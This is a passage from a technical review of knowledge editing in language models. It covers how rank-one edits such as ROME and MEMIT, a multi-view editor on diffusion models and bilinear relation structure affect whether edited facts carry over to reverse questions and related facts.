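$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} -\log P_z[o^* \mid v] \;+\; 0.5\,\frac{\|z - z_0\|^2}{\|z_0\|^2}$$

and keeps $z$ within a distance of $3\|z_0\|$ from $z_0$. The reverse search does the same with the subject as the target. A separate value for each view would amount to many small edits, each tied to one wording. A shared value has to cope with all of them.

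The editor also averages the keys over the views,

$$k_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} k(v)$$

and applies ROME's update with $k_{\text{avg}}$ as the key and the value that the search found. Guo and colleagues estimate $C$, the second-moment matrix in that update, from partly hidden text, since those are the inputs that the model meets as it writes. The method can divide the change among several early layers, as MEMIT does, and one variant spreads it over layers 5 to 7. The main results come from writing at layer 7 alone. Each direction adds one rank-one update, however many views there are, and attention stays as it was.

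### Reverse answers on BAKE

Guo and colleagues added the reverse key and the extra views one at a time to separate their effects. The table shows the percentage of tests passed.

| Version | LLaDA, paraphrases | LLaDA, open reverse | LLaDA, yes/no | Dream, paraphrases | Dream, open reverse | Dream, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 22.35 | 30.59 | – | 20.26 | 18.15 |
| Forward key only | 73.03 | 22.52 | 38.88 | 88.43 | 20.13 | 32.13 |
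| Forward and reverse keys | 65.48 | 42.03 | 41.03 | 87.45 | 72.97 | 44.12 |
| Both keys, all views | 84.56 | 63.24 | 55.60 | 96.25 | 83.57 | 55.75 |

A forward edit doesn't change scores on the open reverse questions, even though both models can attend in either direction and were trained on sentences with either end hidden. A model that can express the reverse answer still won't give it if the question never activates the edit. An edit with only a forward key is like training that never hides the subject, which left reverse accuracy at zero in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning on the new fact did no better than the forward edit, and lowered LLaDA's reverse score to 19.94.

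The reverse key accounts for most of Dream's gain and about half of LLaDA's, and the views that hide relation words account for the rest. A version with only 14 views per direction, six of which had partly hidden relations instead of added phrases, scored 63.81 on LLaDA's reverse questions, so the kind of view matters more than the number.

The unedited models score above zero because the test, like BAKE's 2023 version, compares only the new and old answers. Before any editing, LLaDA preferred the new answer for more than a fifth of the edits. Measured from the unedited models' scores, the gains are 40.89 points on LLaDA and 63.31 on Dream. The editors that Ma, Gu and colleagues tested on GPT-J and Llama-2 by the same lenient rule mostly gained less than three points, but those tests used different models and a different set of edits. The diffusion scores would probably be lower under the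 stricter 2026 rule.

The yes/no questions name the subject, so they may partly test the forward fact. The results support this suspicion, since the forward key raised the yes/no scores by 8 points on LLaDA and 14 on Dream while the open reverse scores stayed flat.

### Measured trigger strengths

For 1,000 BAKE edits to LLaDA, Guo and colleagues also measured the trigger strength of each question, at the token where it was highest.

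| Keys installed | Paraphrases | Open reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Forward and reverse | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Both, all views | 0.62 | 0.61 |

On CounterFact prompts about other subjects, the figure was 0.03 with or without the extra views. With a forward key alone, the reverse questions activated a twelfth of the edit, and the balance between the new and old answers didn't change. This is the most direct published evidence that reverse questions fail because their keys don't match, and that a key at the object fixes the mismatch.

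The measurements fit the explanation for the extra views less well. Guo and colleagues reason that all questions about a fact share a common component $\mu$ in their whitened keys, and that the key from one sentence also contains a part $\nu$ peculiar to its wording. If $\nu$ is perpendicular to $\mu$, the average trigger strength is

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \|\nu\|^2} = \frac{1}{1+\beta^2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\|\nu\|}{\|\mu\|}$$

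A strength of 0.61 would mean $\beta^2 \approx 0.64$. Averaging over enough views should cancel $\nu$ and raise the strength to 1, but it rose only from 0.61 to 0.62 on paraphrases and from 0.56 to 0.61 on reverse questions.

Yet the answers improved a lot. On paraphrases, the average log ratio of the new answer's probability to the old answer's rose from 1.50 to 3.31. Guo and colleagues conclude that the views help on paraphrases mainly by improving the value, because the search has to find a value that works when the relation is partly hidden. The same is probably true of the reverse questions, where a rise of 0.05 in trigger strength can hardly explain a gain of 21 points.

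### What a key at "England" might disturb

The 0.03 figure is for other subjects. Guo and colleagues did not test other facts about the edited object, such as England's currency. Since the key in a diffusion model contains the relation's wording, a question about currency should activate the edit less than it would in a left-to-right model. But the full method averages keys over views that hide much of the relation, which should make the key less specific to "capital of". It is not known whether the edit would still be selective between relations after this averaging.

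On CounterFact, the extra views raised LLaDA's score on neighbouring subjects from 57.13 to 73.73 and barely changed Dream's. Those edits used only forward keys. In a small test with both keys, the researchers made up to 100 edits in a row. About 99 per cent of the edits held, but the score for leaving unrelated facts unchanged fell from 100 to about 67 per cent after ten edits and was 72.7 per cent after 100.

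### Free-form answers and longer names

Choosing between two given answers is much easier than writing one. In the QAEdit benchmark, the model is edited with a statement of the new fact and then answers a natural question in its own words. Guo and colleagues used 2,272 questions that the unedited model had got completely wrong. After Multi-View Edit, 74.5 per cent of LLaDA's answers and 60.7 per cent of Dream's answers to paraphrased questions were still completely wrong. The method also needs the subject, relation and object to be marked, as they are in benchmarks but not in ordinary sentences.

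Diffusion models are hard to edit partly because of how they write longer answers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* adapts MEMIT to LLaDA and Dream, and finds that the last subject token is still the best place to make the edit. In LLaDA, edits succeed 92 per cent of the time when the object is one token long, but only 27 per cent of the time when it is four tokens long. In Llama-3, a left-to-right model of the same size, the rate falls only from 98 to 89 per cent.

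The editor fits its value to an input in which the whole answer is hidden. If the new object is "Inter Miami", the model may fill in one word first and then have to predict the other from an input that wasn't used in the fitting. The researchers took edits after which the model predicted every token correctly with the whole answer hidden, then revealed one correct token. In 33 to 53 per cent of cases, the model then got at least one of the remaining tokens wrong.

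Their remedy is to reveal a random selection of the answer's tokens at each step of the search. This raised success on four-token objects from 27 to 73 per cent in LLaDA and from 34 to 80 per cent in Dream. A version of AlphaEdit with the same change reached 91 per cent in LLaDA. When Guo and colleagues added partly revealed answers to their own editor, the share of LLaDA's answers to paraphrased questions that were at least partly right rose from 25.5 to 43.7 per cent.

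### An editor that leaves the weights unchanged

Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, keep the model's weights fixed and correct its hidden states as it writes. Their editor stores a matrix $U$, whose rows are the vectors of the edited subjects, and a matrix $D$, whose rows are the changes to make. At every step of writing, it adds to each hidden state $h$ in one layer

$$\gamma\,D^{\top}(UU^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}U\,h$$

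where $\gamma$ sets the strength and $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. The product $Uh$ compares the state with the stored subjects, so it determines how strongly each edit acts, much as the overlap between keys does in ROME. The editor keeps only the strongest matches.

Yao and colleagues traced facts in LLaDA to layers 8 to 19, and more to the hidden state as a whole than to the MLP layers. They made their edits at layer 19. They also report that ROME and MEMIT transfer badly to diffusion models. Both findings conflict with the other two studies, which edited early MLP layers with high success. The disagreement may come from the task, since Yao and colleagues were making the model forget facts about invented authors. They also traced only eight facts.

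In the main result, the log probability of the answers to be forgotten fell by 83 nats, where a drop of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. At the same setting, the log probability of the answers the model should have kept fell by 54 nats. At a gentler setting the drops were 1.9 and 1.6 nats, so the editor barely separated the two groups.

Neither this editor nor the adapted MEMIT writes anything at the object, and neither study tested reverse questions. Guo and colleagues' results with a forward key alone suggest that both would leave reverse answers unchanged. This would be a serious gap for forgetting. If a user gives the title of an invented author's book and asks who wrote it, the question contains nothing close to the stored subject, so the model might still produce the name.

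## Models built from scratch in which an edit reaches the reverse fact

In the models described so far, a weight edit changed the reverse answer only if the editor also wrote a key at the object or trained on text that stated the fact both ways. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) built small left-to-right models in which training on one forward statement can also change the reverse answer. They taught the models about invented families, changed one marriage, and checked whether the related facts changed too. The related facts changed in some models but not in others with the same design and training text.

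### One thousand invented families

Each of the 1,000 families has ten members who share a middle and last name, such as Debra Francis Barton, her husband Gary and their daughter Katrina. Eight relations connect them (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister), which gives 36 facts per family. Kim and colleagues wrote each fact in a bare form, such as "Debra Francis Barton husband Gary Francis Barton", which means that Debra's husband is Gary. Each document lists all the facts about one family. They wrote out every document with its facts in 1,000 different orders, for a total of 318 million tokens.

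For half the families, the text leaves out the 12 father and mother facts, which form the test. For example, a model trained on the fact that the son of Curtis Scott Wall is Jacob must complete "Jacob Scott Wall father". The model could learn how "son" and "father" are related from the 500 complete families and apply that rule to the Walls. Ma and colleagues prove that, without such examples, a simplified model learns nothing about the reverse from forward facts alone.

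Kim and colleagues trained 27 models, each with 12 layers and about 206 million weights. They tried nine settings of weight decay, from 0 to 6, with three random starting points for each. Every model learned its training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1, all the models did badly on the withheld facts. At higher settings, some models got nearly all the withheld facts right while others still failed.

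Kim and colleagues compared models that scored under 40 per cent with models that scored above 98 per cent. Each family has three fathers and three mothers, so a model that had learned only each person's family could get a third of the answers right by guessing. The low-scoring models had therefore learned little or nothing about the reverse facts.

Weight decay penalises memorising every fact separately, so it favours a rule that covers many facts. Developers usually train large language models with a weight decay of about 0.1 or less, far below the lowest value at which any of these models succeeded.

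The result seems to conflict with that of Wang and Sun, whose models also saw some facts in both directions but scored zero on reverse questions once names had two tokens. The results may differ because members of a family share most of their name. The prompt "Jacob Scott Wall father" already contains "Scott Wall", so the model can copy that part and only has to work out "Curtis". This makes the task more like the one with single-token names, on which Wang and Sun's models did well.

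### A relation as a matrix

Kim and colleagues attribute the success to the way these models represent relations. Let $s$ and $o$ be a model's vectors for two people. In a bilinear account, each relation $r$ has its own matrix $M_r$, and the score

$$f_r(s, o) = s^{\top} M_r\, o$$

is close to 1 if $o$ stands in that relation to $s$ and close to 0 otherwise. RESCAL, a 2011 method for representing databases of facts, uses the same form.

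In a small example, vectors have three entries, which stand for the positions of mother, father and daughter in a family. Debra is then (1, 0, 0), Gary is (0, 1, 0) and Katrina is (0, 0, 1). Take

$$M_{\text{husband}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{mother}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The husband matrix gives a score of 1 when $s$ is Debra and $o$ is Gary, and 0 for every other pair. Its transpose, which swaps rows and columns, gives 1 when $s$ is Gary and $o$ is Debra, so it represents "wife". The mother matrix gives 1 when $s$ is Katrina and $o$ is Debra. The product of the two matrices is

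$$M_{\text{mother}}\, M_{\text{husband}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which gives 1 when $s$ is Katrina and $o$ is Gary. Her mother's husband is her father, so the product represents "father". (Kim and colleagues write the two factors in the opposite order.)

A model that worked this way would not need a separate entry for the reverse fact. The matrices describe positions rather than particular people, so they apply to every family. If an edit moved another man into Gary's position, he would become Debra's husband and Katrina's father, and Debra would become his wife, with no further edits.

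### Two simpler accounts from pretrained models

Researchers who study ordinary pretrained models have mostly proposed simpler forms. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a model recalls a fact by applying one linear formula per relation,

$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the subject's state in a middle layer and $o$ is the final state from which the model produces the object. They calculated $W_r$ by measuring how the final state responds to small changes in the subject's state and averaging over eight examples. They then checked whether the formula gave the same first token as the full model.

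In GPT-J, the formula worked for most subjects in 48 per cent of the 47 relations tested, such as the instrument a musician plays. It worked badly for others, including a company's chief executive, even though the tests covered only facts that GPT-J knew. Running the formula backwards also made it possible to change the state for Miles Davis so that the model answered "guitar" instead of "trumpet".

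This backward step does not answer reverse questions. The formula ends at the model's state just before it produces "trumpet", which differs from its state after reading "trumpet" in a question. Also, many musicians play the trumpet, so the word doesn't determine which one to name.

The matrices may not even represent separate relations. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the matrix for each relation to the subjects of all the others. Many matrices also worked on relations with a similar kind of answer. The matrix for the country of a capital city, for instance, seems to extract a general "country of" property that also applies to foods. Because of this overlap, the researchers could replace 47 matrices, about 788 million numbers in total, with a structure of fewer than a million. A matrix that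 extracts a country from any input contains little information about which city or dish the country came from.

The translational account is simpler still, with one vector $v_r$ per relation and $o \approx s + v_r$. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a case of this in GPT-2 Medium. When the model works out the capital of Poland, its state at the end of the prompt first represents "Poland", and the MLP output of layer 19 then changes it to represent "Warsaw". When they saved that output and put it into a run on a meaningless prompt that repeated "table mug free China", it pushed the model towards "Beijing". Over all the countries they tried, the saved output moved the right capital from about tenth place to third on average, and made it the top answer 21.3 per cent of the time.

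Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only in one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital. BIRD assumes the same additive form for every relation it edits.

### Testing the three accounts on the families

Kim and colleagues fitted all three forms to their own models, using each person's state at the last token of the name. They fitted the formulas on 125 complete families and tested them on 125 others. A formula that identified the family and the relation but ignored the person would score one third.

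In the models that had inferred the withheld facts, the bilinear form scored above 95 per cent in layers 6 to 9. The linear form scored near chance or below, and the translational form worked only for husband and wife. In the models that had not inferred the facts, none of the three forms worked consistently, although the linear form was usable for some relations in a few of them.

In the same layers of the successful models, the transpose of the bilinear matrix for "husband" also identified wives, and the product of the matrices for "mother" and "husband" identified fathers.

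The transpose test adds less than it seems to. Kim and colleagues fit each matrix by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|X_r - A M_r A^{\top}\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|M_r\|^2$$

where the rows of $A$ are the people's vectors, $X_r$ is a table of ones and zeros that records who stands in relation $r$ to whom, and $\lambda$ keeps the matrix small. Every husband in the data has exactly one wife, so the table for "wife" is the transpose of the table for "husband". Transposing a matrix doesn't change its size, so for the same $\lambda$ the best matrix for "wife" has to be the exact transpose of the one for "husband". The same is true of "brother" and "sister", because every pair of siblings consists of one of each. The test therefore passes whenever the original fit is good. Nothing in the method guarantees the result for products, or the success on families that the fit had not used, so these are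 the better evidence.

A good fit shows that the states contain information in this form, but not that the model uses it that way. Kim and colleagues suggest that attention heads perform the computation, since attention also compares two vectors through a matrix, but they did not test this.

### Fifty new husbands

Kim and colleagues next edited husband facts in the complete families. In the Barton family, for example, an edit could change Debra's husband from Gary to Justin, who is Katrina's father-in-law. (The new husband always comes from the same family. The paper's appendix describes this person as female, apparently by mistake.)

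They fine-tuned the model on the one new statement, changed only the output matrix of the MLP in a single layer, and stopped once the loss fell below 0.2. ROME, which they did not use, changes the same matrix but calculates the change from a formula. They made 50 fine-tuning edits per model and repeated each one separately at all 12 layers.

They tested both the edited statement and the facts that depend on it. After the example edit, Justin's wife should be Debra, the father of Katrina and Henry should be Justin, and Justin's daughter and son should be Katrina and Henry.

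Nearly every direct edit succeeded, whether or not the model had inferred the withheld facts. In the models that had inferred them, the dependent facts also changed reliably, and more of the unrelated facts stayed intact. The dependent facts hardly ever changed in the other models. Kim and colleagues found a close relationship between a model's best bilinear score and its best score for spreading an edit ($R^2 = 0.939$).

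We can't tell the cause from that number. The models that infer withheld facts also have the bilinear structure, and edits spread in them, so each of these properties would correlate with the others. Most of these models were also trained with stronger weight decay than the rest. To show that the bilinear structure makes edits spread, someone would have to damage it in a successful model and check whether edits stop spreading.

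Kim and colleagues found that edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the structure is clearest. They conclude that an edit has to change a person's representation while the model is still forming it, so that later layers use the changed version. This agrees with Shi's result that a new fact carries over to a further reasoning step only if training also changes the middle-layer state that this step uses.

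The dependent facts follow from the edit only because, in Kim and colleagues' training text, a child's father is always the mother's husband. The score therefore measures whether the model applies a rule it has learned. In real life, a woman's new husband does not become the father of her adult children, and Justin already has a wife and two children. Real facts rarely follow rules this strict, so for them it is harder to decide which other answers an edit should change, as the dispute over London and Paris showed.

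The shared names may also help the edit to reach the reverse question. Plain gradient descent with a step of size $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t g_t\, k_t^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over the tokens of the training sentence, $k_t$ is the key at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. (Kim and colleagues used Adam, a method that rescales each weight's change, so this is only approximately right for their edits.) ROME writes at one key, but fine-tuning writes at all of them, including the keys at "Francis Barton". The reverse question "Justin Francis Barton wife" contains these tokens too, so it should activate part of the edit. BAKE's open reverse questions share no name with the edited prompt and get no such help.

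Shared names can't explain the whole result, because the other models read the same tokens and their edits did not spread. But because the names are shared, the experiment doesn't show that an edit can reach a question about an entirely different name. The training text also stated each marriage in both directions for all 1,000 families, so the models never had to infer one direction from the other.

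### When an edit breaks the map

Editing can make a model lose its orderly representation of facts. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in three independent rings. Each ring has eight relations, which link an entity to its neighbours one to four places away in either direction. The relation "one place clockwise" is the inverse of "one place anticlockwise".

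For some of these pairs, the training text used one direction only in combination with other relations. The model still got 94 to 99 per cent of the facts it had never seen stated directly right. When Nishi and colleagues plotted the model's internal states for the entities, the states formed a ring.

They then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour, between one and four places from the true one. To measure the damage, they compared the distances between the states of all pairs of entities before the edit ($D_{\varnothing}$) and after it ($D_*$):

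$$R(D_*) = \frac{\|D_* - D_{\varnothing}\|}{\|D_{\varnothing}\|}$$

The value is 0 if no distance changes. The table shows results for a ring that ROME was not editing and whose facts it used as a sample of what to preserve.

| Distance between true and false neighbour | Accuracy lost (points) | Distortion $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | 75.4 | 27.3 |

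An edit that moves a neighbour by one place does little harm, but larger moves destroy most of what the model knew, even about the other rings. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. It also happened when they used ROME to correct facts the model had learned wrong, which lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Corrections that distorted the representation more also lowered accuracy more ($r^2 = 0.905$). Other editing methods also caused more distortion when the move was larger.

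A two-layer model has little room to keep an edit apart from its other facts, so an edit should damage a larger model less. Nishi and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose states for the months of the year also form a ring. They used MEMIT to install 36 false statements about the order of the months, such as that August comes eight months after January. Each was off by one, two or three months. Larger errors distorted the ring more, and the model's accuracy on a general reasoning test fell gradually instead of collapsing as it had in the small model. They regard this as good evidence, though not proof, that distortion causes the loss of accuracy.

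Other work also links distortion to failed edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for several editors, stronger amplification of a model's internal states generally goes with worse results on the edited facts, unrelated facts and facts that follow from the edit. *ManiEdit* (2026) builds on Nishi and colleagues' results with an editor designed to preserve the shape formed by the existing keys and values.

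### The editor or the model

Kim and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on editing methods and should first ask whether a model is ready to be edited. In their view, no method can make an edit carry over to the facts it implies if the model has no structure linking those facts to the edited one.

That is true of facts the editor never writes, but an editor can also write the reverse fact directly. When Guo and colleagues added a key at the object, Dream's reverse answers improved greatly, with no sign that the model had a shared structure. But every implied fact needs its own edit. Changing Debra's husband would take one edit for Justin's wife, two for the children's father, and two for Justin's daughter and son.

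Being able to answer reverse questions is also not enough for an edit to reach the reverse fact, as the forward-only edits by Guo and colleagues showed. Coda-Forno and colleagues found evidence that models store the two directions separately. This may still be compatible with the bilinear structure, because they compared states that represent whole facts, whereas Kim and colleagues compared states that represent people. A model could represent people in an orderly way and still store a separate entry for each question about them.

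*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) tests how well models take up changes at different levels of a hierarchy of concepts. The editor MEND showed much the same pattern as the study's other methods. The most specific concepts were usually the easiest to change, and changes to general concepts spread down the hierarchy more strongly than changes to specific ones spread up. This is more evidence that the model matters, because failures shared by different methods probably have their cause in the model.

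Little is known about whether large models have anything like the family models' structure. Kim and colleagues say they have not looked for it there, and they doubt that a large model represents all its knowledge in one way. The closest test was discouraging. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) fitted bilinear matrices to the states of Llama-3.1-8B, LLaDA-8B and ModernBERT for relations between common nouns, such as "robin" and "bird". After they subtracted what the same method achieves on random vectors, no relation scored above 0.27 out of 1. When they swapped the two words to check whether the matrices identified the inverse relation, the best score was 0.18, for Llama, and LLaDA scored at most 0.06.

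Their test left out names of people and places, and their main results use the last layer, whereas Kim and colleagues found the structure in the middle layers. A large model could therefore still have such a structure for family ties or capitals. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, tested inverse relations such as "mother" and "child" directly, with multiple-choice questions. The five open models were better at some directions than at others, and replacing the names with invented ones could change the results, which should not happen if a model used one rule for both directions.

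There is better evidence for the broader idea that a model's existing representations limit the effects of new facts. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) studied 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They took relations the models already knew, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then trained a model to pair Paris with "crab" and tested it on Munich, which was not among the training examples.

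Some relations carried over to new places or people much better than others. The best predictor was how easily a linear classifier could read the original answer from the subject's state before training, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across 70 relations in every model. How well the model could recall the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, so a model can recall a fact and still be unable to build on it. Mehri and Schütze did not test reverse questions or weight editors, and their relations map many subjects to a few answers, so we can learn little from their results about whether a model could get from "crab" back to Paris.

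Hase and colleagues ask which language models should count as having beliefs that can be edited at all, rather than working like a database, where changing one entry leaves the others as they were. The family models that failed behaved like a database, while the ones that succeeded behaved more like a person who draws conclusions from what they learn.

No one seems to have varied both the editing method and the model in one experiment. Kim and colleagues used only fine-tuning, and Nishi and colleagues used ROME and its relatives. Someone could run ROME on the family models, both those that inferred the withheld facts and those that did not, after giving every person a name that shares no tokens with the others. ROME's formula suggests that the reverse question would then hardly activate the edit, even in a model with the bilinear structure. If the model's answer to the reverse question changed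 anyway, the formula would not account for something the model does with the edited name.
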